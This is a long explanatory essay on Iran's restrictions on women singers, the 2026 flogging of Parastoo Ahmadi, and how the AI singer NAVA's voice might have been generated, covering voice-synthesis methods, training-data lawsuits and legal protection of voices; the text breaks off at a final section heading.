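Before the 1979 revolution, some of Iran's greatest singers were women. *Female Vocalists, Social Media, and Cultural Policy in Islamic Iran* (Siamdoust, 2020) describes how Qamar-ol-Moluk Vaziri sang without a veil to men and women at Tehran's Grand Hotel in 1924. Ruhollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, banned music outright in one of his first edicts. He soon relented because songs were useful to the new state, but by then most women singers were going into exile.

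The rule against women singing solo has no clear starting date. Rahmani (2025) quotes the ethnomusicologist Parmis Mozafari, who found that officials disrupted occasional performances before anyone announced a rule. Parisa, a celebrated classical singer who performed in traditional dress, learned soon after the revolution that she could no longer sing or teach singing.

The religious case for the ban is weaker than the ban's long survival suggests. It rests on *ghina*, a term in Islamic law for singing that stirs listeners to extreme excitement. In February 1988, answering questions about music, Khomeini allowed men to sing solo, and women to sing with men if the performance was free of corruption. Nobody asked him about a woman singing alone, which Siamdoust takes as a sign that the idea was unthinkable. His successor, Ali Khamenei, was asked a few years later. He ruled that it was acceptable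 if it was not *ghina*, the listener was not seeking sexual pleasure and nothing else about it was corrupt. A veiled woman singing classical Persian songs could plausibly meet those conditions.

Other senior clerics have said all singing by women is forbidden. Ali Jannati admitted while he was culture minister that clerics had reached no consensus, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Culture minister says opinions allowed on women singing solo*.

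In practice a woman may sing in a choir, or solo to an audience of women. But Sepideh Jandaghi, who trained in traditional music for 12 years, said in 2018 that officials blocked women-only solo concerts everywhere except Tehran and a few other cities. The Center for Human Rights in Iran notes in *She’s a Professional Iranian Singer But is Banned from Singing on Stage* that no law required them to do so. Musicians of both sexes also need the culture ministry's approval for their lyrics, music and album covers, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA (2024), though many release albums without seeking it.

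Singing is not a crime in itself, so prosecutors charge women with something else. Anita Papisto, an underground singer in Tehran, says a court sentenced her to 74 lashes for "offending public decency" after she posted performances on Instagram. The human rights group HANA explains that the charge comes from Article 638 of the penal code. Its second clause covers conduct that has no penalty of its own but that a court considers offensive to public decency. In principle, the court has to establish what the defendant did, whether it was public and how it did harm. HANA argues that a woman's voice on social media cannot by itself prove any of this. Papisto has reportedly also lost her passport and phone line, and it is unclear whether she can still appeal.

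Because the law is so vague, officials can ignore a singer for years and then prosecute her for a video much like her earlier ones. She has no list of permitted songs or clothes, so the main way she can protect herself is to stay obscure.

### Parastoo Ahmadi's concert

Parastoo Ahmadi, who had studied film directing, became well known for singing "Az Khoone Javanan-e Vatan" during the 2022 protests. On 11 December 2024 she released a concert filmed at Deir Gachin, an old caravanserai in the desert of Qom province. She sang with male musicians and no audience, her hair and shoulders bare. In a message published with the stream, she called singing "a right I could not ignore" and invited people to listen to "this imaginary concert" (The National, *Iranian singer and team sentenced to lashes and work ban*).

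The police soon arrested Ahmadi and two of her musicians, the pianist Ehsan Beiraqdar and the guitarist Soheil Faqih-Nasiri. They released the men on the evening of 15 December and Ahmadi at about three the next morning. On 23 December, prosecutors in Tehran charged the defendants, who then went home on bail. HRANA, a news agency that monitors human rights in Iran, reported these events in *Singer Parastoo Ahmadi and Members of the “Caravanserai Concert” Team Sentenced*.

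After about a year and a half with little news of the case, a criminal court in Qom tried Ahmadi and eight colleagues behind closed doors in June 2026. It sentenced each of them to 74 lashes and two-year bans on leaving Iran and on artistic work. One of the eight was the photographer Tahmineh Monzavi, whose work has been shown in the United States and Europe. Dadban, a group of Iranian lawyers abroad, said the ruling had no legal validity.

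An appeals court in Qom upheld the sentences in late September. Defence lawyers then tried to delay the flogging, but one of them told the BBC that the enforcement office "insisted on carrying it out immediately", according to Inquisitr's *Iranian authorities flog Parastoo Ahmadi over hijab-free performance* (2026). On Monday 23 November, 18 days after the release of *Azadi*, officials in Qom gave Ahmadi and four men 74 lashes each.

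The evidence that the flogging took place is strong. Reuters' *Iran carries out flogging of singer and her team, Iranian website says* (2026) cites the Iranian news site Emtedad, which quoted the lawyer Mostafa Nili. Al-Monitor's *Iranian singer flogged 74 times for performing without hijab* (2026) adds that a member of the defence team described the flogging to the BBC. These early reports all rely on defence lawyers, and the authorities did not immediately respond to Reuters. But CBS News' *Parastoo Ahmadi, Iranian singer lashed for "outraging public decency"* (2026) reported the flogging as fact the following day, and the United Nations condemned it as odious and akin to torture, according to AFP's *L'Iran inflige 74 coups de fouet à une chanteuse sans voile* (2026).

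Nili named the four men as Faqih-Nasiri, Amin Taheri, Amir Ali Pirnia and Mohsen Lashkari. The Levant Files' *Iran Flogs Singer Parastoo Ahmadi and Four Others Over Hijab-Free Concert* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had happened to the other four people the court had sentenced. Two of the nine had been abroad in June, which may explain part of the gap.

The charge was offending public decency by "producing and publishing obscene and immoral content online". It does not distinguish Ahmadi's singing from her hair, her dress or the presence of male musicians. Most headlines give her missing headscarf as the reason for the punishment, but that alone is an unlikely explanation, since many Iranian women now go out without a headscarf and the police enforce the rule selectively. It also cannot explain why the men were flogged. They were punished for helping to make a video and put it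 online.

Ahmadi could reasonably have hoped to avoid the lashes even after her conviction. HRANA's *74 Lashes Sentence for Singer Mehdi Yarrahi Carried Out in Tehran* counts at least 131 people sentenced to flogging in 2024, the year of the concert, but only three documented cases that year in which officials carried out the sentence. Some floggings probably went unreported, because officials have little reason to publicise them and victims may be afraid to. Still, a sentence of lashes often seems to have served as a threat.

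The authorities may have wanted to make an example of Ahmadi. Iranian insiders who spoke to Reuters for *Iran's Flogging of Singer Was Warning From Anxious Hardliners, Insiders Say* (2026) called the flogging a display of force by a clerical elite struggling to make people obey. If they are right, Ahmadi's fame made her punishment more likely. Giving a singer inside Iran a larger audience, even to help her, could therefore put her at greater risk, which supports de Witte's caution about using a voice from there.

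### The same song

Ahmadi's concert included "Az Khoone Javanan-e Vatan", which allows a rough comparison of a woman and an AI singer. NAVA's version had more than 13 million views on Instagram by March 2026. Ahmadi's whole concert had about 3.3 million on YouTube by late November, nearly two years after she posted it. The platforms count views differently, and people are more willing to play a short clip than start a concert, but NAVA's version still reached a very large audience much faster.

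The concert led to a night in detention for Ahmadi, almost two years of legal proceedings, 74 lashes and the loss of her right to work or travel until 2028. Mehr gained international press coverage and hologram bookings from NAVA's video. The charge against Ahmadi covered the whole concert, and no report mentions the judge singling out this song, so she might well have received the same sentence for a concert of love songs.

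Using NAVA avoids the risks that women face when they sing in Iran, but mostly because Mehr works in London. If he had filmed an Iranian woman there singing the same verses with her hair uncovered, no official in Qom could have flogged her either. If he had made NAVA in Tehran, a prosecutor could have accused him of producing and publishing immoral content online, as one accused Ahmadi's guitarist. The wording of that charge does not require a real woman, though nobody appears to have tested in court whether an artificial woman's bare head and voice offend public decency.

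An AI singer protects someone inside Iran if it hides who made the recording. This could matter a good deal to women who now must choose between two kinds of career. The singers Siamdoust interviewed could be visible online and perform abroad, or they could keep quiet and hope for permits to teach and to sing to women at home. One of them deleted all her videos to get a permit for a women-only concert and later regretted the effort. A singer who released music through an AI character could in theory have both careers, as long as nobody connected her with it.

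The authorities can't arrest a recording, whether the singer is human or an AI. Ahmadi's concert was still on her YouTube channel on the day officials flogged her, and the publicity has presumably brought it new viewers. But NAVA lacks a person for the authorities to punish in place of the recording, which spares somebody a great deal of suffering. In March eWeek's headline called NAVA "a symbol of resistance", and in November CBS News used the same phrase for Ahmadi, though only Ahmadi had taken a risk.

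### Other singers

Women who follow the dress code can get into trouble too. In the 2010s Majid Derakhshani, a respected composer and player of the tar, a long-necked lute, made videos with young women who sang classical Persian music in headscarves. The videos became popular online and on Persian television channels based abroad. In October 2013 Iranian media reported that one of the singers, Mahdieh Mohammadkhani, had become the first woman since the revolution to sing solo in public, with the culture minister in the front row. She was on tour in Europe at the time, but the false report led to calls for the minister to resign.

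The musicians then spent years dealing with security agents and courts. Mohammadkhani told Siamdoust that officials took her to a place where they were holding thieves and prostitutes. She lived abroad for about a year to avoid a travel ban. Sahar Mohammadi could not leave the country for a year, and many fellow musicians avoided her for fear of getting into trouble too. Derakhshani lost the right to work for a year and to travel for two, and eventually left Iran.

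One judge told the musicians that no law prohibited women from singing solo, so the authorities had charged them with collaborating with the foreign-based channels. Several officials seemed embarrassed. A judge apologised to one singer, and an immigration officer told another that he and his wife loved her music. The system evidently works even when some officials do not believe in it. These singers were less defiant than Ahmadi, and the authorities treated them less harshly, but the ban still did lasting damage to their careers.

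Men can sing solo in Iran, so their cases help distinguish the punishment of dissent from the ban on women's voices. Shervin Hajipour wrote "Baraye", the best-known song of the 2022 protests, which won a Grammy. The authorities arrested him soon after it spread, and he says they barred him from working for three years. When he announced an officially licensed debut album in December 2025, some opponents of the government turned against him. One account with nearly 250,000 followers called him "a regime-made figure" (Sinaiee, 2025, *Iran protest anthem crooner takes heat for official license on debut album*). Hajipour replied, "I don't want to leave Iran. I just want to work."

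Mehdi Yarrahi, another male singer, had released a protest song against the compulsory headscarf. On 5 March 2025 officials in Tehran gave him 74 lashes, according to Hengaw's *The inhumane sentence of flogging carried out against dissident artist Mehdi Yarrahi* (2025).

NAVA's anthem would therefore be risky for a man in Iran as well, at least when people hear it as a protest. A woman who sang it would also break the ban on women's singing. Hajipour's quarrel with his critics shows another problem that an AI singer never faces. He needed a permit to earn a living from music at home, and lost some of his reputation by getting one. NAVA doesn't have to earn a living in Iran, so nobody can accuse her of compromising with the ministry, and she can more easily remain a pure symbol.

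### Who can still be punished

De Witte's claim is true of NAVA itself, but a song involves more people than its singer. Anyone in Iran who plays on a NAVA track, films a video for it or writes its lyrics would be in much the same position as the men on Ahmadi's team. A woman who secretly supplied the voice would be in more danger. Someone who sent a recording to Mehr in London could even be charged with collaborating with media abroad, as Derakhshani's singers were.

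The Instagram followers whose faces went into NAVA are probably much safer, even if some of them live in Iran. Mehr blended many faces, so an official would struggle to recognise any one woman. They would be in more danger if Mehr had publicly thanked them by name or if someone obtained his files.

The risk to people who merely share NAVA's songs is hard to estimate. Courts have treated contact with foreign media very harshly during the war. At the end of November 2026, human rights groups said that the Supreme Court had upheld a death sentence against a female video blogger. The authorities accused her of giving a picture of a missile strike site to a Persian-language outlet outside Iran, according to Iran International's *Iranian blogger faces execution over alleged photo of missile strike* (2026). Her case is a poor guide to the likely punishment for reposting a music video, because a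 picture of a bombed site has possible military value and a song does not. Instagram users have praised NAVA's anthem openly. The police cannot pursue everyone who watched it, but they could add a shared song to the file of someone they already wanted to prosecute.

Relatives are another possible target. In 2019 Iranian agents arrested Alireza Alinejad, whose sister Masih, a journalist in the United States, campaigns against the compulsory headscarf. A court later sentenced him to eight years in prison. Published examples involving the families of exiled musicians are much harder to find. Such cases may be rare, or families may prefer not to publicise them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian singer sentenced to 74 lashes for performing without hijab* (2026), a relative spoke about Ahmadi's sentence only anonymously, for fear of reprisals. The scarcity of published cases is therefore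 weak evidence that families are safe.

An exile who sang on *Azadi* might have had to worry about her parents in Iran, which is the best reason for preferring an AI singer even to a woman in Berlin or Milan. But Mehr was born in Iran, and if he has family there, officials could put pressure on them over NAVA just as they could over a human singer's record. He has put his own name to the project and given interviews about its politics. Using NAVA therefore shifts the risk from a singer to Mehr, who can at least judge it for himself, as an exiled singer could.

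### NAVA's audience inside Iran

The more people in Iran have heard NAVA, the more could get into trouble over her or take comfort from her. eWeek repeated a claim from The Guardian that over 70% of her song's audience was inside the country. The claim probably came from Mehr originally. Instagram shows owners of professional accounts which countries their viewers come from, but outsiders cannot see that breakdown.

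If the share applies to the 13 million views The National reported, about nine million came from Iran. But the figure covers only one song in the early months of 2026, so it doesn't measure how many Iranians have listened to *Azadi*.

Location figures for Iran are unreliable. The government has blocked Instagram since 2022, and Iranians get round the block with virtual private networks, which make a phone appear to be in another country. Counting by internet address would therefore miss many viewers in Iran, and the true share could be higher than 70%. But the internet blackout makes a high share less likely, because it kept people in Iran from watching. Some may have seen the video before or after the worst of the blackout, and others had better connections than most. Iranians complain of "tiered" internet access, in which the state lets favoured groups online before others. NAVA's audience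 during the blackout may have included an unusual number of people with privileged internet access.

Mehr has not published a dated copy of Instagram's own country figures, which would help settle the matter. Until he does, the percentage is best treated as his side's estimate.

### Avin, the state's AI singer

Iranian officials approve of a rival to NAVA, the AI singer Avin, which was promoted in 2026 at the state-backed Fajr music festival. Avin is known abroad mainly through a short mention in eWeek, which cites the newspaper Tehran Times. The mention leaves out what officials said about Avin and whether the voice is a woman's. Avin is a female name in Kurdish, which suggests a female character, but the name does not show that Avin sang solo or that men were in the audience.

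If officials let Avin sing alone in a woman's voice to men and women, they allowed software to do what Jandaghi, with her 12 years of training, is not allowed to do. Their objection would then be to living women singing on stage, rather than to the sound of a female voice. Using an artificial woman's voice could not be an act of resistance in itself, since the state would be doing it too. Critics of *Azadi* could also argue that de Witte and the festival had both presented a female voice without a woman singing. None of this follows if Avin has a male voice or sings only in a choir.

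Religious doctrine could support either banning or allowing an AI female singing voice. Khamenei's conditions concerned the style of the singing and its effect on the listener, and a convincing AI voice could excite a listener as much as a human one, so a strict cleric might forbid both. But Khomeini ruled that the state's survival could take priority over Islamic law, and on that basis he permitted ideologically useful music in the 1980s. Officials who wanted a female voice for patriotic songs could use the same reasoning to allow an artificial one.

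The authorities have already borrowed other symbols they used to distrust. In November 2025 Sinaiee described how, after a 12-day war with Israel, they had put up a statue celebrating a pre-Islamic king and added patriotic songs to religious mourning ceremonies. Aref Qazvini's anthem mourns young people who died for their country, so with a different video it might suit a government at war. Iranians heard NAVA's version as a protest partly because it spread while the state was killing protesters. If Avin sang the same words at Fajr, they could have nearly the opposite meaning.

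## How an AI singing voice is made, and from whose recordings

Software can produce an artificial voice for the opening line of NAVA's anthem in three ways. Text-to-song generation makes a whole recording from lyrics and a description. Singing voice synthesis produces singing from a written melody. Singing voice conversion changes the sound of a person's singing. Mehr could have used any of these or combined them, and his choice affects who sang, who wrote the tune and whose permission he needed.

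In Latin letters the line is "Az khoon-e javanan-e vatan laleh damideh", which The National translates as "From the blood of the youth of the homeland, tulips have blossomed". It has 14 syllables and 29 phonemes, or separate speech sounds. The line is harder for software because written Persian normally leaves out short vowels, including the "-e" that links "blood" to "youth" and "youth" to "homeland". A program that pronounced every word correctly but left out those two vowels would sing 12 syllables to a tune written for 14.

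| Method | What a person supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-song generation | The verse and a description of the style | Tune, timing, pronunciation, voice and accompaniment |
| Singing voice synthesis | The verse, the notes and their lengths, and a choice of voice | Pronunciation, fine timing and the sound of the singing |
| Singing voice conversion | A sung performance of the verse, and recordings of the target voice | The new sound of the voice |

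### Text-to-song generation

To use a text-to-song model, Mehr would paste in the verse and type something like "melancholy female voice, Persian classical music with French folk guitar". He would not need to sing, play or read music. He would not need the poem either, because Suno can also write lyrics. The company told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that it uses language models to turn a request for a song about a road trip into lyrics, and to expand a phrase such as "'90s hip hop" into fuller style instructions.

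A song model rarely works on raw sound, because it contains too much data. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 measurements per second for each channel, so a six-second sung line has about 265,000. Developers therefore train a codec, a program with an encoder that compresses sound and a decoder that restores it. *Muse* (2026) uses a codec called MuCodec, which represents each short stretch of audio as one of 16,384 numbered codes, or tokens. At about 25 tokens a second, the sung line becomes roughly 150 tokens.

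A language model then generates those tokens in order. It receives the description, the lyrics and any audio tokens it has already produced, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If the tokens so far sound like "Az khoon-e java-", for example, the model should favour tokens that continue with "-nan". The tokens also encode the pitch, the singer's tone and the guitar. Finally, the decoder turns the sequence back into sound.

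The main alternative is latent diffusion. The encoder compresses the music into lists of continuous numbers, called latents, rather than tokens from a fixed set. The model starts with random noise in place of those numbers and removes the noise in several steps, guided by the text. It works on the whole passage at once instead of finishing "khoon" before starting "laleh".

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that most current systems use token models or latent diffusion. Many newer ones combine the two, with a language model planning the song and a diffusion model producing the sound. OpenAI's Jukebox could generate songs with vocals in 2020, but the sound was poor and each song took hours. Some music models now generate audio faster than it plays.

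Suno's models have no separate component for vocals. The company told Sequoia Capital that the models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments". *HeartMuLa* (2026) cites MelodyLM as an example of a system that instead generates vocals and accompaniment in separate stages.

If Mehr used a model like Suno's, the software might generate NAVA's voice from certain instructions each time rather than store it, so the next song could come out in a noticeably different voice. To keep her recognisable, Mehr could give the model an earlier recording to imitate, or use Suno's Personas feature, which carries the character of one song's vocals over to another. De Witte would also need the vocal without its accompaniment, and ordinary separation software can usually extract it.

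### Singing voice synthesis

Singing voice synthesis requires a composer to choose a note and a length for each of the 14 syllables. If the composer puts the "la" of "laleh" on the A above middle C and holds it for two beats at 120 beats a minute, the model has to sing that syllable for one second at about 440 vibrations a second.

*SongSong* (2026), a paper on Chinese songs, describes a typical process. The program converts the words into phonemes, and one model predicts how long each should last. For a one-second syllable made of an "l" and a vowel, it might give the "l" 0.08 seconds and the vowel 0.92. The program adds up these durations to find the length of the recording, and another model works out the pitch at each moment, including slides and vibrato.

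A diffusion model then produces a mel spectrogram, a chart of how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. If the chart has 100 columns a second, the "l" fills eight of them and the vowel 92. A neural network called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. It works quite differently from Kraftwerk's vocoder.

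*Controllable Singing Voice Synthesis using Phoneme-Level Energy Sequence* (2025) describes DiffSinger, an influential system that works this way, and VISinger, which generates a waveform directly from the score. *Synthetic Singers* (2026) explains that the task is difficult partly because one score allows many good performances. The score does not specify how hard to attack "khoon" or when to breathe before "laleh", so the model has to fill in these details based on the singers in its training data.

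Recent systems require less technical preparation from the composer. *VocalRender* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on 2,300 hours of singing, that needs only the lyrics, pitches, note values and tempo a composer would normally write down. In direct comparisons, listeners rated its singing 0.42 points more natural than that of the strongest competing system.

Persian classical music doesn't suit these programs well. Its modes use some intervals that fall between the notes of a piano, and its singers are known for tahrir, a rapid ornament a little like yodelling. A program that accepts only standard notes can't represent those intervals unless the user adjusts the pitch by hand. A text-to-song model can learn them from recordings, and voice conversion can copy them from the person singing.

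### Singing voice conversion

Voice conversion starts with somebody singing the whole line, a performance producers call a guide vocal. Mehr could have sung it himself, or a woman could have sung it without the public knowing.

The software extracts the content and the pitch from the guide. The content is a moment-by-moment description of the sounds being pronounced, with as little information as possible about whose voice it is. The software tries to discard the timbre, the quality that makes two people singing the same note sound different. A decoder that has learned the target singer's timbre then combines it with the content and pitch to produce a new recording.

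The user can also shift the pitch. Raising a melody by *n* semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so moving it up an octave, or 12 semitones, doubles them. If a man sang "la" at 220 vibrations a second, the note would come out at 440, within a comfortable range for many women. The software would keep his timing, his slides between notes and his emphasis on particular words. Some of his accent and breathing would probably remain too, because the software can't perfectly separate a voice from what it sings.

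Copying a voice's timbre takes little material. The makers of RVC, a popular free program, recommend at least ten minutes of clean recordings of the target voice. The target doesn't have to be a real person, since software can also blend voices or design a new one. Fortune's *AI can now turn anyone into a K-pop star* (2025) describes tools from the South Korean company Supertone that let artists develop a singing voice to suit their idea instead of relying on their own voice.

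Commercial products blur these categories. The Music Network reports that when Suno polished Fawaz's rough vocal, it also refined his phrasing and gave him an American accent. Strict voice conversion would have kept his phrasing, so Suno was evidently using his performance only as a starting point. Someone who sang a guide vocal for NAVA this way might have contributed the tune but very little of the delivery.

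Little has been published on how well these methods handle Persian. In *FaVC*, Serajian, Najafzadeh Rahaghi and colleagues (2025) presented what they called the first transcribed, parallel and balanced Persian dataset for voice conversion. "Parallel" means that different people say the same sentences, so a model can compare voices while the words stay constant. The recordings are of speech rather than singing, and the fact that such a dataset appeared only in 2025 suggests that researchers have had much less Persian material than English or Chinese.

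The popularity of NAVA's anthem suggests that software can sing Persian acceptably. But Mehr may have thrown away dozens of bad attempts before he got a good one, so the anthem is a poor guide to how well the software usually performs.

### What is known about NAVA's voice

Neither Mehr nor de Witte appears to have disclosed which software produced the voice for the anthem or *Azadi*, or whether anyone sang a guide vocal for either. By contrast, the American hip-hop producer Timbaland named Suno as the platform behind the music of TaTa, an AI singer he launched in 2025, according to Michigan Public. When Mehr wrote on LinkedIn that "the models are free", he was probably referring to image generators rather than music software, because he went on to write that anyone can "generate a face".

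Aref Qazvini, who died in 1934, wrote the anthem's words, so their copyright has expired and Mehr needed no permission to use them. It is less clear who wrote the melody, since eWeek does not name a composer for the part-Iranian, part-French setting. Mehr might have written the new parts, asked a musician to write them or accepted whatever a text-to-song model generated.

For *Azadi*, even the source of the words is unclear. Johan schrijft presents the EP as a collaboration between de Witte and Mehr, and de Witte presumably produced the techno tracks behind the voice. The songwriting credits that KNTXT registers with a collecting society should show who claims the lyrics and vocal melodies, but they would not identify the software or a guide singer who wrote nothing.

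Magnetic Magazine (2025) described 555n, a performer guided by the composer Gadi Sassoon, as an "ethically-trained AI performer" on "Diaspora", a single with NAVA. That NAVA is almost certainly the human singer in Milan, so the article gives no information about how Mehr trained or chose a voice for his character.

Mehr most likely used text-to-song generation for the anthem, because it is cheap and requires neither a singer nor a written score. He could plausibly have used voice conversion instead, which makes it easier to keep the same voice across songs. He may have changed methods for *Azadi*, where de Witte needed vocals that fit a fixed club tempo.

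If Mehr used text-to-song generation, nobody sang NAVA's part, so the claim to consent and payment belongs to the many singers whose recordings trained the model. Each contributed only a little to the result, and most will never know it. Mehr could not realistically have asked them all, so the company that collected the recordings is mainly responsible, although he could have chosen a different company.

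Singing voice synthesis makes consent easier to check. Developers often build these systems from recordings that singers made for the purpose, as Saki Fujita did for Hatsune Miku, and they can produce the contracts. Somebody must also have composed the melody. If that person was an Iranian woman, the complaint that no Iranian woman took part would be wrong, even though she did not sing.

Voice conversion involves at least one real performance. If Mehr sang the guide himself, a record about the silencing of women would contain a man's singing with a woman's timbre. Many critics would probably like that even less than a fully generated voice. If an Iranian woman sang it, the record would have a real singer in disguise, which would answer much of the criticism, provided she agreed to the arrangement and was paid. If the target voice belongs to a real person, that person would have to consent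 as well.

### Training data, lawsuits and licences

Suno trained its models on other people's recordings. Its early speech model, Bark, was trained on "real audio of real people", according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. In August 2024, answering a lawsuit, Suno told an American court that the training data for its music models included tens of millions of recordings, covering practically every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. Suno argued that American law allowed this as fair use, an exception to copyright for certain purposes.

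Such a collection would almost certainly include Persian music, and quite possibly several versions of "Az Khoone Javanan-e Vatan". Free models are not necessarily more transparent. ACE-Step 1.5, a song model anyone can download, learned from 1.8 million songs, but its developers didn't document which ones. Stability AI documented its sources for Stable Audio Open, which learned from recordings whose owners allow reuse, but that model can't produce realistic singing. In 2024 or 2025, at least, a producer who wanted both a convincing voice and a full list of its sources had few options.

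The lawsuit that drew this admission from Suno began in June 2024, when the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Boston and its competitor Udio in New York. They accused both companies of copying their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. WBUR (2026) reported in February that Sony was the only major that had settled with neither company. Warner was the only major that had a deal with Suno when Suno's co-founder defended the company in MusicRadar's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, so Universal's case against Suno was also continuing.

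In late October 2026, Modrzejewski and colleagues described litigation over training data as continuing alongside selected settlements and licences. No American court had issued a final ruling on whether music companies may train on recordings without permission.

The settlements change what the companies can offer. After its agreement with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading songs they had generated, and many left in frustration. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told WBUR that it was moving towards a service where fans can alter the work of artists who agree to take part. Under Warner's deal with Suno, Warner's artists were promised a choice over whether new AI music could use their voices, names and likenesses.

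Iranian singers would benefit much less. A contract with Warner covers Warner's artists, while much of the Persian pop made in exile came out on small Los Angeles labels such as Caltex and Taraneh. Iran has also never joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, so music first released there may have little protection abroad. Even if Suno wanted to pay a singer in Tehran, American sanctions would make it difficult. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that commercial agreements alone do not show that musicians consented or were paid fairly, which seems especially true for musicians whose labels took no part in the negotiations.

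GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, has led the litigation in Europe. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in its favour against OpenAI, finding that the company's language models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs and that this infringed copyright. GEMA had also sued Suno in January 2025, accusing it of generating songs too close to hits such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Modrzejewski and colleagues cite another judgment from the Munich court in 2026, most likely in the Suno case. Koda, GEMA's Danish equivalent, has also sued Suno.

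English law may matter more to Mehr because he works in London. A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court there rejected an argument by the picture agency Getty Images that an AI image model was itself an illegal copy of its photographs. The judge found that the model did not store them. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the German court believed that the software in its case had kept the lyrics, since users could get them back out with simple prompts.

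GEMA's cases are about lyrics and compositions, and the major labels' cases are mainly about recordings. Even if GEMA and the labels won every case, a singer would not automatically gain control over software that sounds like her.

### The legal protection of a voice

If somebody records Parastoo Ahmadi singing Qazvini's line, several rights can apply to the recording. Copyright in the words has expired, but whoever wrote a new melody or arrangement may have copyright in it. The producer usually owns the recording, and many countries give the performer a say over copies of her performance. None of these rights covers the timbre of her voice, which isn't specific to this song.

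American copyright law explicitly allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one. If a human impressionist sang the line exactly like Ahmadi, the owner of her recording could not sue under that law. An AI model is different because its developer normally has to copy real recordings to train it. The training may therefore be illegal even when the resulting imitation is legal.

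Some American states protect the voice separately. In 1988 a federal appeals court sided with Bette Midler after an advertising agency working for Ford hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song, but the court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product broke California law. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act goes further by protecting people's voices against unauthorised simulation, including by AI.

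German courts can treat a person's voice as covered by their general right to control how others use their personality. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. In Britain, a singer has no general right in her voice, though she may be able to sue for passing off if people wrongly believe that she made or endorsed a product. She would normally have to show that the public already knew her.

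Fame therefore makes a voice easier to protect. Midler could prove that people recognised hers. De Witte wanted to speak for singers whom the Iranian authorities have kept off the stage. A woman who has been kept off it for her whole career would struggle to prove that people recognised her voice, even if NAVA sounded exactly like her, so she would be among the least able to stop somebody copying it.

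### Learning from many voices and copying one

Few people think a singer needs permission to learn by listening to other singers, and supporters of AI music often say the same about software. The comparison is reasonable when a model has learned general facts, such as how Persian singers pronounce "kh" or how a folk melody tends to end, but much weaker when the model reproduces a particular song or an identifiable person's voice.

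*Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by comparing models to students of Bob Dylan. One student might learn to write imaginative songs of their own, another might memorise his lyrics, and a third might do a bad impression of his voice. All three have listened to the same records, so knowing that a model was trained on Dylan is not enough to tell which student it resembles.

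Lyrics alone can lead a model to copy an existing song. Vohra and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers gave song models the words of popular songs and got close imitations of the originals. The models still copied when the researchers replaced "mom's spaghetti", a famous phrase from an Eminem song, with the similar-sounding "Bob's confetti". A filter that blocks artists' names or exact lyrics would miss such a request.

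Vohra and colleagues then looked for traces of artists inside ACE-Step 1.5. They took 2,000 English-language songs, 20 by each of 100 artists, and gave the model only the lyrics, with any mention of the artist's name disguised. They recorded the model's internal activity and trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from it. A random guess would be right 1% of the time. The classifier was right 34.4% of the time when it used the output of the part of the model that processes lyrics, compared with 8.5% for a classifier that used only the words in each song.

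The model had apparently learned a good deal about which artists go with which kinds of lyrics. Much less of this was detectable in the finished audio, where a classifier identified the artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Genre may explain part of the result, since recognising hip-hop, for example, rules out most of the 100 artists. But when the researchers tested each genre separately, with 20 artists and a 5% chance of guessing correctly, the classifier still scored between 12.8% and 20.8%.

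These results do not show that ACE-Step sang in the artists' voices, because the classifier could have picked up the arrangement, rhythm or phrasing instead. The experiment included no Persian songs. The model's training list is also unknown, so the researchers could only assume that it had been trained on these popular tracks. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that lyrics can make a song sound more like the artists associated with them.

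NAVA's anthem would be a good test, because Qazvini's words are famous and singers have recorded them many times. If Mehr typed them into a text-to-song model trained on those recordings, the model could have drawn on Shajarian's or Ahmadi's phrasing even if he didn't ask for it. The French folk elements suggest that the anthem does not simply reproduce an existing version. They are weaker evidence about the voice, because software can combine one singer's style with an unrelated accompaniment.

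The idea that a model learns from many voices may also be less reassuring for Persian. If a model was trained on thousands of women singing in English but only a few dozen singing in Persian, each of those few dozen could have much more influence on how it sings Qazvini's line. That influence might be mostly on pronunciation, though. The timbre could come from women singing in French or English, in which case NAVA's voice would draw less on Iranian singers than her language suggests.

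Researchers could help to settle whether NAVA copies anyone by using voice-comparison software to measure how similar her vocals are to recordings of well-known Persian singers. They would first need to find the usual score for two unrelated women, because a shared language and style could raise it. If NAVA scored far higher than that against one singer, Mehr would need to explain the similarity. A low score against famous singers would be less conclusive, since the source could be someone obscure.

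An accidental resemblance can do damage, as the dispute over HAVEN's "I Run" showed. Copying becomes much more likely when a producer gives the model a reference recording, because the model is meant to imitate the voice in it. Chen and colleagues list high similarity to a chosen speaker as a strength of VocalRender. This helps a singer who wants to make a demo in her own voice with software, but it also helps anyone who wants to imitate her without permission.

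Holly Herndon has avoided most of these problems by making her own training data, as she did for Holly+, her voice clone from around 2021. She told Scientific American that this makes her models sound unique, while models trained on everything tend to sound average. In 2024 she and her partner, Mat Dryhurst, recorded 15 British choirs to train models for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. Their arrangement gave the singers a say in how others could use the recordings.

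Mehr could make NAVA's voice in a similar way. Some of the followers whose faces went into NAVA might be willing to lend their voices too. Twenty Iranian women abroad could each record an hour of Persian singing, agree on how he may use the recordings and share the income. A voice model trained on all the recordings would make his phrase "a collective portrait" true of the voice as well as the face. He would probably still rely on a base model that someone else had trained on other recordings, but the women whose voices people heard would have consented to their use.

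## Whether listeners can hear an AI voice, and whether they mind

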